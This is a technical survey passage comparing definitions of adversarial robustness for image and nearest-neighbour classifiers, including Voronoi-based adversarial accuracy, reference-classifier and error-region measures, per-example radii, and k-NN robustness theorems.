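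Non-convex cells also occur under norms other than l-infinity. According to Reem (2013), in *Topological properties of sets represented by an inequality involving distances*, mathematicians have long known that a norm gives convex cells for every pair of data points if and only if it is Euclidean.

Even when a cell isn't convex, it contains the straight line from $x$ to each of its points. If an attack step ends outside the cell, the evaluator can therefore shrink the whole perturbation until a nearest-neighbour search returns $x$ again. This takes a handful of searches and, unlike the stopping rule, lets the attack continue.

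Ties are a harder problem, because VAA never tests a point that belongs to no cell. With data points at (0, 0) and (2, 0), the two wedges of tied points open upwards from (1, 1) and downwards from (1, −1), widening at 45 degrees on each side. In the l-infinity ball of radius 3 around (0, 0), a square with area 36, the two wedges have a combined area of 8. So 22% of the ball belongs to neither cell. In general the share is

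$$\frac{2(\epsilon-1)^2}{4\epsilon^2}\qquad\text{for } \epsilon \ge 1,$$

which approaches one half as ε grows.

Criado, Joswig and Santos (2019) show in *Tropical bisectors and Voronoi diagrams* that, for norms whose unit ball has flat faces, tied points fill a full-dimensional region if and only if the two data points lie in a common hyperplane parallel to one of those faces. For l-infinity, this means that the data points have the same value in at least one coordinate. Randomly arranged points would rarely meet this condition, but images often do because they need to match in only one pixel value. Nearly all MNIST digits, for example, have black corners. If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image were independent and uniform over 256 levels, only about six in a million pairs of images would differ in every value.

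Small changes in the data can also reassign these regions. If the second data point moves from (2, 0) to (2, 0.01), the whole upper wedge joins its cell and the whole lower wedge joins the cell of (0, 0). An error at (1, 5), which previously counted against neither example, then counts against the second. *Voronoi diagram of orthogonal polyhedra in two and three dimensions* (2019) uses such tiny shifts to remove ties, and notes that this is equivalent to giving the data points an order of priority. Adopting that rule would make VAA cover every point, but part of the score would depend on an arbitrary order.

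Another option is to combine an l-infinity ball with Euclidean cells. Wang and colleagues do this when they use a linear program to search for the smallest l-infinity perturbation that fools a Euclidean 1-NN classifier. The ball adds only the constraints $-\epsilon \le \delta_i \le \epsilon$, so the region is convex and a quadratic program can again compute the projection. The program has to include both the ball's and the cell's constraints, because projecting onto one and then the other may now leave the ball.

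The price is a weaker link to SAA. A Euclidean boundary reaches into the l-infinity ball as soon as

$$\epsilon \;\ge\; \frac{\|z-x\|_2^2}{2\,\|z-x\|_1},$$

where the denominator contains the sum of all absolute pixel differences. This threshold is never more than half the l-infinity distance between $x$ and $z$, and it can be much less. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.6 in one value and by 0.02 in all the others, it is about 0.013. The boundary would then cut into a ball of radius 8/255, even though the images are 0.6 apart under l-infinity.

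### More data can raise the score

VAA can change a great deal as the data set grows, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose that inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, that every input belongs to class A, and that a classifier wrongly answers B only between 0.50 and 0.51. The data points sit at the centres of equal intervals, and ε is 0.05. The example and all the figures in the table are new to this report.

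| Data points | Clean accuracy | SAA | VAA | Accuracy with other-class regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 100% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 89% | 99% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 89% | 99% | 89% |

With 10 data points, the cells are as wide as the balls, and the error lies in the cell of the point at 0.55. With 1,000 data points, 110 are within 0.05 of the error and count as failures under SAA. Each cell is then 0.001 wide, so only 10 cells contain any of the error. The classifier mislabels those 10 data points even without an adversary, so VAA equals clean accuracy and no longer measures robustness.

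The same-class boundaries cause this, because the data contain only one class. Other-class regions, which are drawn without regard to other examples with the same label, are full balls here and give the same result as SAA at every sample size. This is a good reason to prefer them when data sets differ in size.

For images the effect is probably milder, because the data do not fill the space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell note that when samples densely cover a surface, their cells become narrow along the surface but stay long in the directions that lead away from it. For example, if the 1,000 data points lie on a horizontal line in the plane and the error is moved to a rectangle that is 0.01 wide and starts 0.02 above the line, clean accuracy is 100%, VAA is 99% and SAA is 89.8%. Under VAA, the adversary can reach the error only from the 10 data points directly below it. With dense data, VAA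 therefore weights an error by the width of its projection onto the data, while SAA weights it by the number of examples within reach.

Researchers testing robustness often attack only a random subset of the test images to save time. For SAA, this adds sampling error but no bias. For VAA, the evaluator must still compute the cells from the full data set. In the table's example, attacking 10 evenly spaced points with cells computed from only those 10 gives 90%, whereas the VAA for all 1,000 points is 99%.

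### Wrong labels and repeated images

A wrong label also moves the boundaries. If an annotator had mislabelled the point at 0.505 as B in the table's set of 100 data points, the classifier that predicts B between 0.50 and 0.51 would match every label. Its VAA would rise from 99% to 100%, while its SAA would stay at 89%. Its accuracy with other-class regions would rise from 89% to 100%, because the mislabelled point shrinks the regions of the ten nearby A's that used to reach the error.

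A classifier that answers A everywhere is right about every input, but it scores 99% on all three measures because it disagrees with the false label. SAA still gives it a higher score than the classifier that reproduces the mistake, while both Voronoi-based measures give it a lower one. If the B label were correct, the Voronoi-based measures would rank the two classifiers correctly. Other-class regions are more stable than VAA when the sample size changes, but in this example a single false label changes them much more than it changes VAA.

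The definition fails when a dataset contains exact copies of an image. No point is strictly closer to an image than to its copy, so both cells are empty and the adversary has no permitted points, not even the image itself. If the copies have the same label, the evaluator can delete one. Other-class regions don't require this, because only images with a different label limit them. If the labels differ, both regions are empty under either rule, and someone has to correct a label or remove the images.

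Near-copies have a subtler effect. Suppose a CIFAR-10 data set contains a photograph and a version in which every pixel value is one level (1/255) higher. The l2 distance between them is 0.217, so the boundary between their cells passes through the usual ball of radius 0.5. Within the ball alone, an adversary could raise every pixel value of the photograph by about 2.3 levels, but the cell boundary limits the average increase to half a level.

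The constraint has no effect on perturbations that leave the average brightness unchanged, and in 3,072 dimensions it removes a negligible share of the ball's volume. A near-copy therefore protects a classifier only in the direction in which the two images differ. This could still matter for data sets with many systematic variants, such as shifted or brightened versions of each image or successive video frames. VAA would then be least sensitive to errors in the directions in which the variants differ, unless the evaluator used other-class regions.

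### Training or test points as cell centres

An evaluator also has to choose which data set defines the Voronoi cells. Kim and colleagues state their nearest-neighbour theorem for the training data, but VAA on those data mostly measures how well a network has fitted them. For example, at small radii, where VAA equals SAA, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues examined would score far higher on its training images than on test images.

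If the evaluator attacks test examples, their regions stay disjoint only if the test examples are also one another's rivals. Taking rivals only from the training set, even though it is larger, can bring back the conflict that VAA was meant to remove. Suppose the four points at 0, 1, 4 and 9 are the training set, and the test set has a B at 5 and an A at 5.5. Measured against the training points alone, the region around the B extends from 4.5 to 7 and the region around the A from 4.75 to 7.25. Once ε reaches 0.5, each region contains the other test point, and no classifier can be correct on both regions.

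Pooling the two sets solves this but makes the cells smaller. For CIFAR-10, the pool would have 60,000 images, six times as many as the test set alone. Adding an image can shrink an example's region but never enlarge it, so VAA on the same test images either stays the same or rises. Other-class regions can also shrink, but only when the added image has a different label from the example. A VAA score therefore means little unless the evaluator reports which images were attacked and which ones defined the cells.

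### Other distances

The choice of distance can decide which example an error counts against. With data points at (0, 0) and (8, 4), the point (5, 0) is closer to the second under l-infinity, equally far from both under l2, and closer to the first under l1, which adds up the coordinate differences. If the two data points have different labels, a classifier must give (5, 0) the second point's label under l-infinity and the first point's label under l1, while neither label is required under l2.

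Pixel distances poorly reflect what an image shows, so an evaluator might prefer a distance that a network learned from people's judgements of similarity. The network turns each image into a list of features $\varphi(x)$, and the distance between two images is the l2 distance between their features. Kim and Malde's neighbour-based bounds still hold for this distance because their proofs use only the triangle inequality.

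If $\varphi$ is linear in the pixels, each rival still contributes one linear constraint, and the quadratic program works as before. The attack is harder to run if $\varphi$ is a deep network, because the cell boundaries are flat in feature space but curved in pixel space. The quadratic program no longer applies, and a straight line from $x$ may leave the cell more than once. Checking whether a point is in a cell takes only one pass through the network and a nearest-neighbour search, but to run the attack, the evaluator has to use the stopping rule or a penalty for leaving the cell.

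The more serious risk is that an adversary can attack the learned distance. If a change too small to see moves a cat's features next to a dog's, the altered picture falls in the dog's cell, and VAA then counts "dog" as the correct label for a picture of a cat. The evaluation becomes circular if the distance comes from the classifier being evaluated. The nearest-neighbour theorem holds for any distance, so a classifier that labels each input by its nearest data point in its own feature space has a VAA of 100% when the same features define the cells, however easily an adversary can manipulate them. A learned distance therefore has to come from a different network, and an evaluator would first need evidence that this network's features are robust.

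## Other ways to define what the adversary may do

VAA keeps balls from conflicting by cutting each one off at the edge of its Voronoi cell. Other proposals keep the whole ball but look up the true class at each perturbed point, fit the region to the distribution behind the data, or give every example its own radius. According to *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), researchers have no agreed definition of adversarial risk, which makes their results hard to compare. The proposals differ in which points the adversary may use, where the true label at those points comes from, which classifier scores best, and what an evaluator must know to compute the score.

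### Leaving out points where the true class changes

SAA assumes that an example's label holds throughout its ball. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, keep the ball but remove every point where this assumption fails. They take the true class from a reference classifier $g$, which for images would be human vision. The adversary region is then

$$R_{\mathrm{ref}}(\epsilon;x)=\{x'\in\mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon) : g(x')=g(x)\}.$$

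A perturbation is adversarial if it moves the input to a point in this region where the tested classifier disagrees with $g$, even though the two agree on the original input. If the classifier mislabels the original input, Suggala and colleagues count this as an ordinary error. Their adversarial risk is the share of examples that the classifier mislabels only because of the adversary.

Under this definition, accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Suggala and colleagues prove that if $g$ is a Bayes classifier and training minimizes the clean error plus λ times the adversarial risk, every classifier that reaches the minimum is also a Bayes classifier. Adversarial risk is never negative, because the adversary can always leave the input unchanged, and the risk of $g$ is zero. Since $g$ also has the lowest possible clean error, it minimizes both terms, and any classifier with a higher clean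 error has a higher total.

SAA gives the same guarantee only under a margin condition, which requires that some Bayes classifier almost never changes its label within ε of an input. Suggala and colleagues illustrate this with inputs spread evenly over two squares of side 2, with a gap of 2 between them. The label is 1 with probability 0.7 in the right-hand square and 0.3 in the left-hand one, so a classifier that switches midway between the squares errs on 30% of inputs, the lowest possible rate. When they trained linear classifiers on 100,000 examples against l-infinity perturbations, the clean error stayed at 30% up to ε = 1 but could be higher for larger ε.

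When ε is between 1 and 3, the adversary can push a share (ε − 1)/2 of each square across the middle, so the midway classifier's error under attack is 0.3 + 0.35(ε − 1). A classifier that gives every input the same label has an error of 0.5 with or without an attack, so it has the higher SAA once ε exceeds about 1.57. If the midway classifier is the reference, crossing the middle changes the true class and doesn't count, so that classifier remains the best at every radius.

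Suggala and colleagues left open whether the margin condition holds for real images at the usual radii. Bartoldson and colleagues later labelled attacked CIFAR-10 images, and their results suggest that the condition fails at 8/255 for at least a few percent of the images.

Suggala and colleagues dispute the tradeoff that Tsipras and colleagues describe, but the theorem does not fully refute it. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, a Bayes classifier relies on the weak features. If it were the reference, a perturbation that reversed those features would also change the reference's label, so it would not count as adversarial. But if the reference were a person who looked only at the one feature that is hard to change, that person would keep the original label and the tradeoff would return. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that a tradeoff can arise when the reference is not a Bayes classifier.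 They consider the Bayes assumption reasonable because the reference usually supplies the labels too.

Even with a Bayes reference, high clean accuracy does not imply robustness. In one construction, Suggala and colleagues add a tiny weight for each of many irrelevant features to an optimal linear classifier. With 10,000 such features, each weight has magnitude 0.01. The clean error rises by at most two percentage points, but an adversary who shifts every irrelevant feature slightly towards the wrong label succeeds on at least 95% of examples, because the small effects add up. The reference does not use those features, so its label stays the same and all of these perturbations count as adversarial.

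### Requiring the right answer at every point

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort definitions by what they compare with the classifier's answer at the perturbed point. Prediction-change definitions use its answer at the original input, and definitions such as SAA use the true label of the original. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the true label of the perturbed point itself. Under this error-region definition, an example passes if

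$$f(x') = g(x')\quad\text{for every } x' \in \mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon).$$

The adversary may again use the whole ball, and the best classifier is the reference. Unlike Suggala and colleagues' definition, this one counts invariance-based adversarial examples as errors, because a classifier must change its prediction when the true class changes.

These definitions give different results on the data points at 0, 1, 4 and 9, which have labels A, B, B and A. The reference here is the 1-NN classifier, which switches at 0.5 and 6.5, and ε is 1. A classifier with a single switch at 6.5 is wrong everywhere below 0.5. Those errors lie in the balls around both the A at 0 and the B at 1, so its error-region accuracy is 50%, while its SAA is 75%. The 1-NN classifier has an error-region accuracy of 100% and an SAA of 50%, so neither measure is always stricter. Suggala and colleagues' definition gives 75%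 for the single-switch classifier and 100% for 1-NN. It never gives a lower accuracy than the other two measures, because any perturbation that succeeds under it also succeeds under both of them.

Diochnos and colleagues compare the definitions on strings of random bits, using rules that answer yes only if every bit on a given list is 1. Suppose the true list has 10 bits, and the learned list has those 10 and 90 more. The true answer is yes for only one string in 1,024, so the learned rule, which almost never answers yes, is about 99.9% accurate. Changing its answer takes about 50 flips on average, which makes it look very robust. But an adversary can make it wrong by setting the 10 bits on the true list to 1, which takes about 5 flips. The true answer is then yes, but the learned rule still answers no. FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm, produces overlong lists like this for many true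 rules.

Although the true rule scores perfectly, a rule that is almost right can score very badly. If a classifier errs on 1% of random strings of length $n$, an adversary who may flip about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits can change half of all strings into ones the classifier gets wrong. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips. Diochnos and colleagues prove this for every classifier and every true rule, but only for uniformly random bits. They say the result does not cover image distributions.

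### Constant or correct in the ball

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues call SAA's requirement "constant in the ball" and the error-region requirement "exact in the ball". The two differ most sharply on parity rules. A parity rule outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits on a fixed list are 1, so flipping any one of those bits changes the output. If the adversary may flip one bit, then on every input the true rule fails the constant-in-the-ball test but passes the exact-in-the-ball test.

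The constant version is much easier to use because an evaluator needs only the label of the original input, and it still makes sense when no rule determines the labels. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that this version guarantees a classifier's stability, though it may reduce accuracy, and that researchers have studied the exact version much less.

The exact version requires true labels away from the data, and no amount of data may be enough to determine them. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the true label is either the first bit or the second bit of the input, and the two bits agree in every input that the distribution produces, so a learner can't find out which rule is true. But flipping either bit makes the rules disagree, so whatever the learner chooses, its average risk over the two possibilities is at least one half. They extend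 this argument to show that, even against an adversary who flips one bit, the only classes that can be learned efficiently for all distributions are those with one rule, or with two rules that disagree on every input.

Voronoi cells do not solve this problem either. A string whose first two bits differ is one flip away from two strings that the distribution can produce, and these have opposite labels. If the data set contains both, the string is in no cell, so VAA does not test it.

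### Where a reference can come from

People are the obvious reference for images, but they cannot label every point an attack visits, which may be hundreds per image. The studies in which people labelled attacked images had them label only the final image from each attack. Under Suggala and colleagues' definition, an evaluator could not drop the 727 invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found, but would have to continue the attack on them, looking for a perturbation that keeps the true class. The network's score would be between 73.71% and 80.98%, depending on how often the attack succeeded.

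Suggala and colleagues suggest that a large network, already trained on related data, could serve as the reference during training. This is risky for evaluation because neither definition counts a mistake that both networks make, so a tested network could score well by having the same weaknesses as the reference. For example, if a perturbation makes both networks classify a cat as a dog, the class has changed under the reference-classifier definition, and "dog" is correct under the error-region definition.

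The 1-NN classifier is a cheap reference that needs only the data set and a distance. With it, Suggala and colleagues' region contains every point of the ball whose nearest data point has the same label as the example (ignoring ties). This region always contains the other-class Voronoi region cut off at the same radius, and it can be larger. For the A at 0 and ε = 9, the other-class region runs from −9 to 0.5. The reference region also includes the stretch from 6.5 to 9, where the nearest data point is the other A. Hence

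SAA ≤ accuracy with a 1-NN reference ≤ accuracy with other-class regions ≤ VAA.

The 1-NN classifier scores 100% on the last three. But as ε grows, the reference region becomes less useful, because a single error anywhere in A's territory eventually counts against every example of A. Voronoi-based regions avoid this by assigning errors to nearby examples.

### Regions fitted to the distribution

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri define both the region and the true labels using the data distribution instead of a finite data set. The region around an input x contains every point that is closer to x than to any input where x's class is not the more likely one.

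These regions resemble other-class Voronoi regions but behave very differently when labels are noisy. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that an input $x$ has the positive label with probability $x$. The positive class is more likely above 0.5, so the region of the input 0.8 contains everything above 0.65. But in a large sample, about a fifth of the data points near 0.8 have the negative label. The other-class Voronoi region of a positive example there shrinks towards nothing as the sample grows, and so does its Voronoi cell. The 1-NN classifier has a VAA of 100% because it reproduces every noisy label. Over Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's regions, the best score is 75%, which a classifier achieves by switching labels only at 0.5.

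Because a learner with finite data can only approximate the ideal boundary, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also define smaller regions. For a constant κ between 0 and 1, a point $x'$ belongs to the region of $x$ if

$$d(x,x') < \kappa\, d\big(x', \text{opposite class}\big),$$

where the opposite class includes inputs at which the two classes are equally likely. On a line with κ = 1/2 and the opposite class all on one side, the region extends a third of the way towards the nearest opposite input and three times as far in the other direction.

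This lopsided shape detects the wrap-around classifier's fault, which neither SAA nor a separate ball for each example can detect. The two classes fill the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and the wrap-around classifier is wrong below −4. For an example at −2, the region with κ = 1/2 runs from −5 to −1, so it includes some of the errors. The same is true of every example below −1.5, a quarter of the total, so the wrap-around classifier scores 75%. The midpoint classifier scores 100%. The edge classifier, which switches at 1, scores 50% because it fails on almost all of the right-hand class. These scores do not depend on sample size, unlike VAA's penalties for the two faulty classifiers.

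The evaluator has to know where data can occur and which class is more likely there, which is unrealistic for photographs. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) similarly argues that robustness requirements should follow the distribution's margins. It constructs cases in which the best classifier under a single shared radius differs drastically from the most accurate one. It also gives a version of its adaptive loss for finite samples and a matching data augmentation method that expands training examples by amounts fitted to the data.

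### A separate radius for each example

Giving each example its own ball is a smaller change, because existing attacks and verifiers work without modification. The radius can be half the distance to the nearest example of another class, which gives the largest ball (excluding its surface) that fits inside the other-class Voronoi region. For the examples at 0, 1, 4 and 9, the radii are 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 2.5. The 1-NN classifier is correct throughout all four balls, and the classifier that switches at 0.5 and 8.4 fails on the A at 9, as it should. Other classifiers can also have perfect scores, since errors outside the balls do not count.

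For images, this rule would probably make the balls too large. Every CIFAR-10 training image would have an l-infinity radius of at least 27/255, but perturbations of 25/255 can already change the class people see. An evaluator could instead end each ball at the smallest perturbation that changes the true class, but finding that perturbation again requires a reference.

The radius can also come from the network. In instance-adaptive adversarial training, each training example has its own radius, which could grow while the network withstands the attack and shrink when it fails. This is legitimate in training because a separate test over independently chosen regions can show whether it helped. Measuring robustness this way would be circular, because if the evaluator sets each radius to the largest value at which the tested network stays correct, every network's adversarial accuracy equals its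 clean accuracy. The classifier that switches at 0.1 and 6.5 would score 100% on the four examples, because the ball around the A at 0 would stop at 0.1. Taking the radii from a different network removes the circularity, but the test is then least demanding on the examples where that other network is weakest.

### Keeping the ball and changing the count

Some measures keep the ball and the original label and change only how errors are counted. Curves of accuracy against ε show how far from the data the errors begin, but not how much of each ball they fill. Under probabilistic robustness, an example passes if the classifier mislabels at most a share κ of its ball, so a few isolated errors no longer matter. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, attribute this measure to Robey and colleagues (2022) but object that κ is arbitrary. Their alternative, tower robustness, is the probability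 that the classifier correctly labels a random point in the ball around a random example.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Mu and Lim report a lower bound on tower robustness of over 90% for a network trained with Robey and colleagues' method and slightly above 80% for one trained against PGD. Both figures are well above the best adversarial accuracy on the leaderboard, 73.71%, because a random perturbation is much weaker than a chosen one. For example, if a classifier is wrong everywhere beyond a flat boundary a tenth of the radius from the centre of a 3,072-dimensional l2 ball, an adversary needs to move only a tenth of the radius to reach an error, but fewer than one random point in 50 million lies beyond the boundary. Sampling also needs many points to show that an error rate is very small. According to Mu and Lim, Robey and colleagues drew 100 points per example. Even if the classifier is correct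 on all 100, it could still be wrong on almost 3% of the ball at the usual 95% confidence level. These measures are therefore suited to random disturbances and are of little use for assessing robustness to an attacker.

Adversarial sparsity, which Olivier and Raj introduced in 2023, is closer to the usual epsilon-ball measure. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, describe it as the average distance to the nearest successful perturbation in the l-infinity ball, with larger values indicating greater robustness. They used it to test whether a new training loss, an upper bound on the usual adversarial loss, improves networks trained by fast one-step methods. They trained the networks at a radius of 8/255 and measured sparsity at 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.

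The new loss raised the accuracy of one fast method, FGSM-CKPT, under AutoAttack from 37.22% to 41.53%, and raised its sparsity at all four radii. You and Lee report higher sparsity for every method they measured. But the new loss reduced the accuracy of another method, FGSM-RS, under AutoAttack from 43.34% to 38.48%. If their sparsity comparison included FGSM-RS, the loss raised its sparsity while lowering its accuracy. You and Lee also interpret higher sparsity as a sign of fewer successful perturbations, but distance alone does not show this, since a ball can contain one error near its centre or many near its surface.

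### Comparison of the definitions

The table compares the definitions that change the region or the source of the true label. The entries for the best classifier assume that each example's given label matches the reference, except in the distribution-fitted case, which allows noisy labels.

| Definition | Points the adversary may use | Source of the true label there | Best classifier | What the evaluator must know |
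|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | The whole ball | The example's own label | Depends on ε, and may mislabel clean examples if balls conflict | Labels, distance and ε |
| Reference classifier (Suggala and colleagues) | Points of the ball where the reference keeps its label | The reference | The reference | The reference's labels throughout the ball |
| Error region (Diochnos and colleagues) | The whole ball | The reference | The reference | The reference's labels throughout the ball |
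| VAA | The part of the ball inside the Voronoi cell | The nearest data point | 1-NN | The full data set, distance and ε |
| Other-class Voronoi region, with a ball | Points of the ball closer to the example than to any data point of another class | The nearest data point | 1-NN | The full labelled data set, distance and ε |
| Distribution-fitted region (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri) | Points closer to the example than to inputs where its class is not the more likely one | The more likely class at the nearest input the distribution can produce | The Bayes classifier, extended to other points by distance | The more likely class wherever the distribution produces data |
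| Own radius, set from the data | A ball reaching halfway to the nearest example of another class | The example's own label | Any classifier correct in every ball, including 1-NN | The full labelled data set and distance |
| Own radius, set from the tested network | The largest ball in which the network stays correct | The example's own label | Any classifier with 100% clean accuracy | The tested network's own errors |

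## What region-based measures show about nearest-neighbour classifiers

On the data that define the cells, the 1-NN classifier has a VAA of 100% at every radius, yet a tiny perturbation can often change its prediction on a new input. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is always negative below 0.4 and always positive above 0.6, and in between the probability of a positive label rises linearly from 0 to 1. A 1-NN classifier built from a very large sample labels about 93% of new inputs correctly, but its SAA at ε = 0.1 is 60%. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the classifier copies noisy labels, so its prediction flips back and forth over tiny distances. Every input in that stretch or within 0.1 of it therefore fails.

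The classifier's SAA is also about 60% on its own training data, so the failure is not specific to new inputs. VAA stays at 100% because each example's cell shrinks as the sample grows.

### When labels are uncertain

The k-NN classifier takes a majority vote among the k data points nearest to an input. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, study how it behaves on two-class data under l2 as the number of training examples, $n$, grows. They measure its robustness at an input $x$ by the distance from $x$ to the nearest point with a different prediction. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that $x$ has the positive label. If k stays fixed, and η is continuous near $x$ and strictly between 0 and 1 there, they prove that this distance shrinks to zero. (They also assume that the inputs have a density, so that training examples eventually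 crowd in around $x$.)

The proof uses many small, non-overlapping balls close to $x$. With enough training data, every ball contains at least k examples, so the k nearest neighbours of each ball's centre lie inside that ball and the votes at different centres are independent. At each centre, all k neighbours are negative with probability at least some $p > 0$. The chance that this happens at none of $m$ centres is at most $(1-p)^m$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows. The same argument applies to positive neighbours. So there is almost certainly a point predicted negative and a point predicted positive very close to $x$, and one of these predictions differs from the prediction at $x$.

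If 10% of the labels near $x$ are negative, 44 balls are enough for a 99% chance that at least one centre has a negative nearest neighbour. For k = 3, the proof needs about 4,600 balls because it requires all three nearest neighbours to be negative. Fewer balls would be enough in practice, since two negative neighbours win the vote. A larger fixed k therefore delays the problem without preventing it.

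A 1-NN classifier can keep high clean accuracy while its SAA tends to zero at every positive radius. For example, if 10% of labels are wrong in every region of the input space, a new input and its nearest neighbour have the same label with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so clean accuracy tends to 82%.

Wang and colleagues prove that k-NN becomes as robust as the Bayes classifier if k grows quickly enough with the sample size $n$. It must be at least of order $\sqrt{dn\log n}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In the example with inputs between 0 and 1, the Bayes classifier switches class at 0.5 and has an SAA of 80% at ε = 0.1, so the SAA of k-NN would rise from 60% towards 80%.

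Robustness needs more neighbours than accuracy does because the vote has to be right at every point near $x$, and the adversary will look for the one place where it is wrong. In outline, the formula comes from a bound that holds for all balls at once. In any ball, the measured share of positive examples differs from the true share by at most about $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. But a ball around k neighbours holds only a fraction $k/n$ of the data, so the error in its average label can be $n/k$ times as large:

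$$\frac{n}{k}\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{dn\log n}}{k}.$$

This is small only if $k$ is well above $\sqrt{dn\log n}$. The bound may be loose, since it allows the same error for small balls as for large ones. Wang and colleagues leave open whether $k$ has to be this large.

A k of this size is too large to be useful for images. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives about 40,800 neighbours, ignoring constants, which is most of the data set. Reducing k to 1% of the data would take roughly 600 million images.

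### When classes are separate

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider the opposite case, in which labels are certain and the classes do not touch. As in their volume theorem, each class is a smooth surface, and the classifier has to be correct at every point within ε of it. Let $r$ be half the distance between the closest points of two classes, and suppose ε < $r$. The training examples form a δ-cover if every point of each surface is within δ of an example from the same class. Their Theorem 2 states how dense this cover has to be.

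Take a point $q$ within ε of class A. Some point $a$ on A's surface is then at most ε from $q$, and some training example $x$ from A is at most δ from $a$. By the triangle inequality, $x$ is at most ε + δ from $q$. Any point of another class is at least $2r$ from $a$, so it is at least $2r-\epsilon$ from $q$. The 1-NN classifier is therefore correct at $q$ whenever

$$\epsilon+\delta < 2r-\epsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta < 2(r-\epsilon).$$

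The theorem also allows equality, which leaves the possibility of a tie.

For comparison, they define an idealized ball-based learner. It is sure to be correct only within $r$ of each training example, the radius at which balls around different classes begin to touch. To be correct at $q$, it needs an example of class A within $r$ of $q$, which the cover guarantees if ε + δ ≤ $r$, or

$$\delta \le r-\epsilon.$$

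The factor of 2 arises because 1-NN only compares distances. It can predict class A even when the nearest example of A is much farther away than $r$, as long as the examples of other classes are farther still.

Twice the spacing may not sound like much, but the number of examples needed to cover a surface grows very quickly with its dimension. Theorem 3 shows this for two flat plates that are 2 units apart, so $r=1$. Let $m$ be the dimension of each plate (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call it $k$). If $q$ is directly above a point of one plate at height ε, an example within δ of that point is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon^2+\delta^2}$ from $q$. The other plate is $2-\epsilon$ away. For 1-NN, the condition is

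$$\epsilon^2+\delta^2 \le (2-\epsilon)^2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \le 2\sqrt{1-\epsilon}.$$

The ball-based learner needs $\epsilon^2+\delta^2\le 1$, or $\delta\le\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$. On plates that are large compared with δ, the number of examples in a cover is proportional to $1/\delta^m$, so the ball-based learner needs more examples than 1-NN by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{2\sqrt{1-\epsilon}}{\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}}\right)^{m} = \left(\frac{4}{1+\epsilon}\right)^{m/2}.$$

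Since ε is below 1, this factor is always more than $2^{m/2}$. At ε = 0.5, it is 2.7 for two-dimensional plates, 135 for ten dimensions and about 18,000 for twenty.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on a 450-point grid on two squares, with δ = 1. For this grid, the theorem guarantees that 1-NN is correct up to ε = 0.75 (barring ties), but guarantees nothing for the ball-based learner at any positive ε. If the grids on the two squares line up, the 1-NN boundary lies exactly halfway between the squares, so 1-NN is correct for every ε below 1.

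The exponential advantage of 1-NN in sample size is over a learner that may behave arbitrarily outside the balls around its training points. Real networks do not, and those that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained with balls stayed fairly robust even in codimension 500. The advantage also doesn't make 1-NN practical. For plates 20 units wide in each of twenty dimensions, a regular grid dense enough for 1-NN at ε = 0.5 has about 10³⁰ points per plate. The ball-based learner needs 18,000 times as many, but nobody could collect either data set. Both sampling conditions depend on the dimension of the surface on which the images lie, not on the number of pixels.

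### Finding the smallest perturbation

These theorems describe very large or very dense samples. For an actual data set, an evaluator can measure how far an adversary has to move each input to change the prediction. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) computes this distance exactly for 1-NN under l2 by solving one quadratic program for every Voronoi cell with a different label and keeping the closest point found. A k-NN classifier's prediction is also constant within convex cells, but each of these order-k Voronoi cells consists of all points that share the same k nearest data points. With 10,000 data points and k = 3, there are 167 billion possible sets of neighbours, too many to solve a program for each.

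*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2020) presents GeoAdEx, an algorithm that searches outward from the input. It starts in the cell that contains the input and lists that cell's faces by distance from the input. It crosses the nearest face and checks the majority label in the cell behind it. If the label is still right, it adds that cell's faces to the list. It repeats this with the nearest remaining face until it enters a cell with a wrong label.

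Suppose k is 3, class A has points at 0, 1 and 2, class B has points at 4 and 5, and the input is at 0. The search starts in the cell of {0, 1, 2}, which ends at 2, where 0 and 4 are equally far away. The next cell is that of {1, 2, 4}, which still has a majority of A's. It ends at 3, where 5 replaces 1 among the three nearest points and the majority becomes B. The smallest perturbation is therefore 3. The search looks at only three cells, although there are ten ways to choose three of the five points.

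Because the search crosses faces in order of distance, the first wrong cell it enters contains the closest adversarial example. If it stops early, the distance to the last face it crossed is a lower bound on the distance to the closest adversarial example, and the distance to the closest one found so far is an upper bound. Two neighbouring order-k cells differ in one data point. Sitawarin and colleagues prove that the new point's ordinary Voronoi cell must border that of at least one of the k points it joins, which reduces the number of faces to check.

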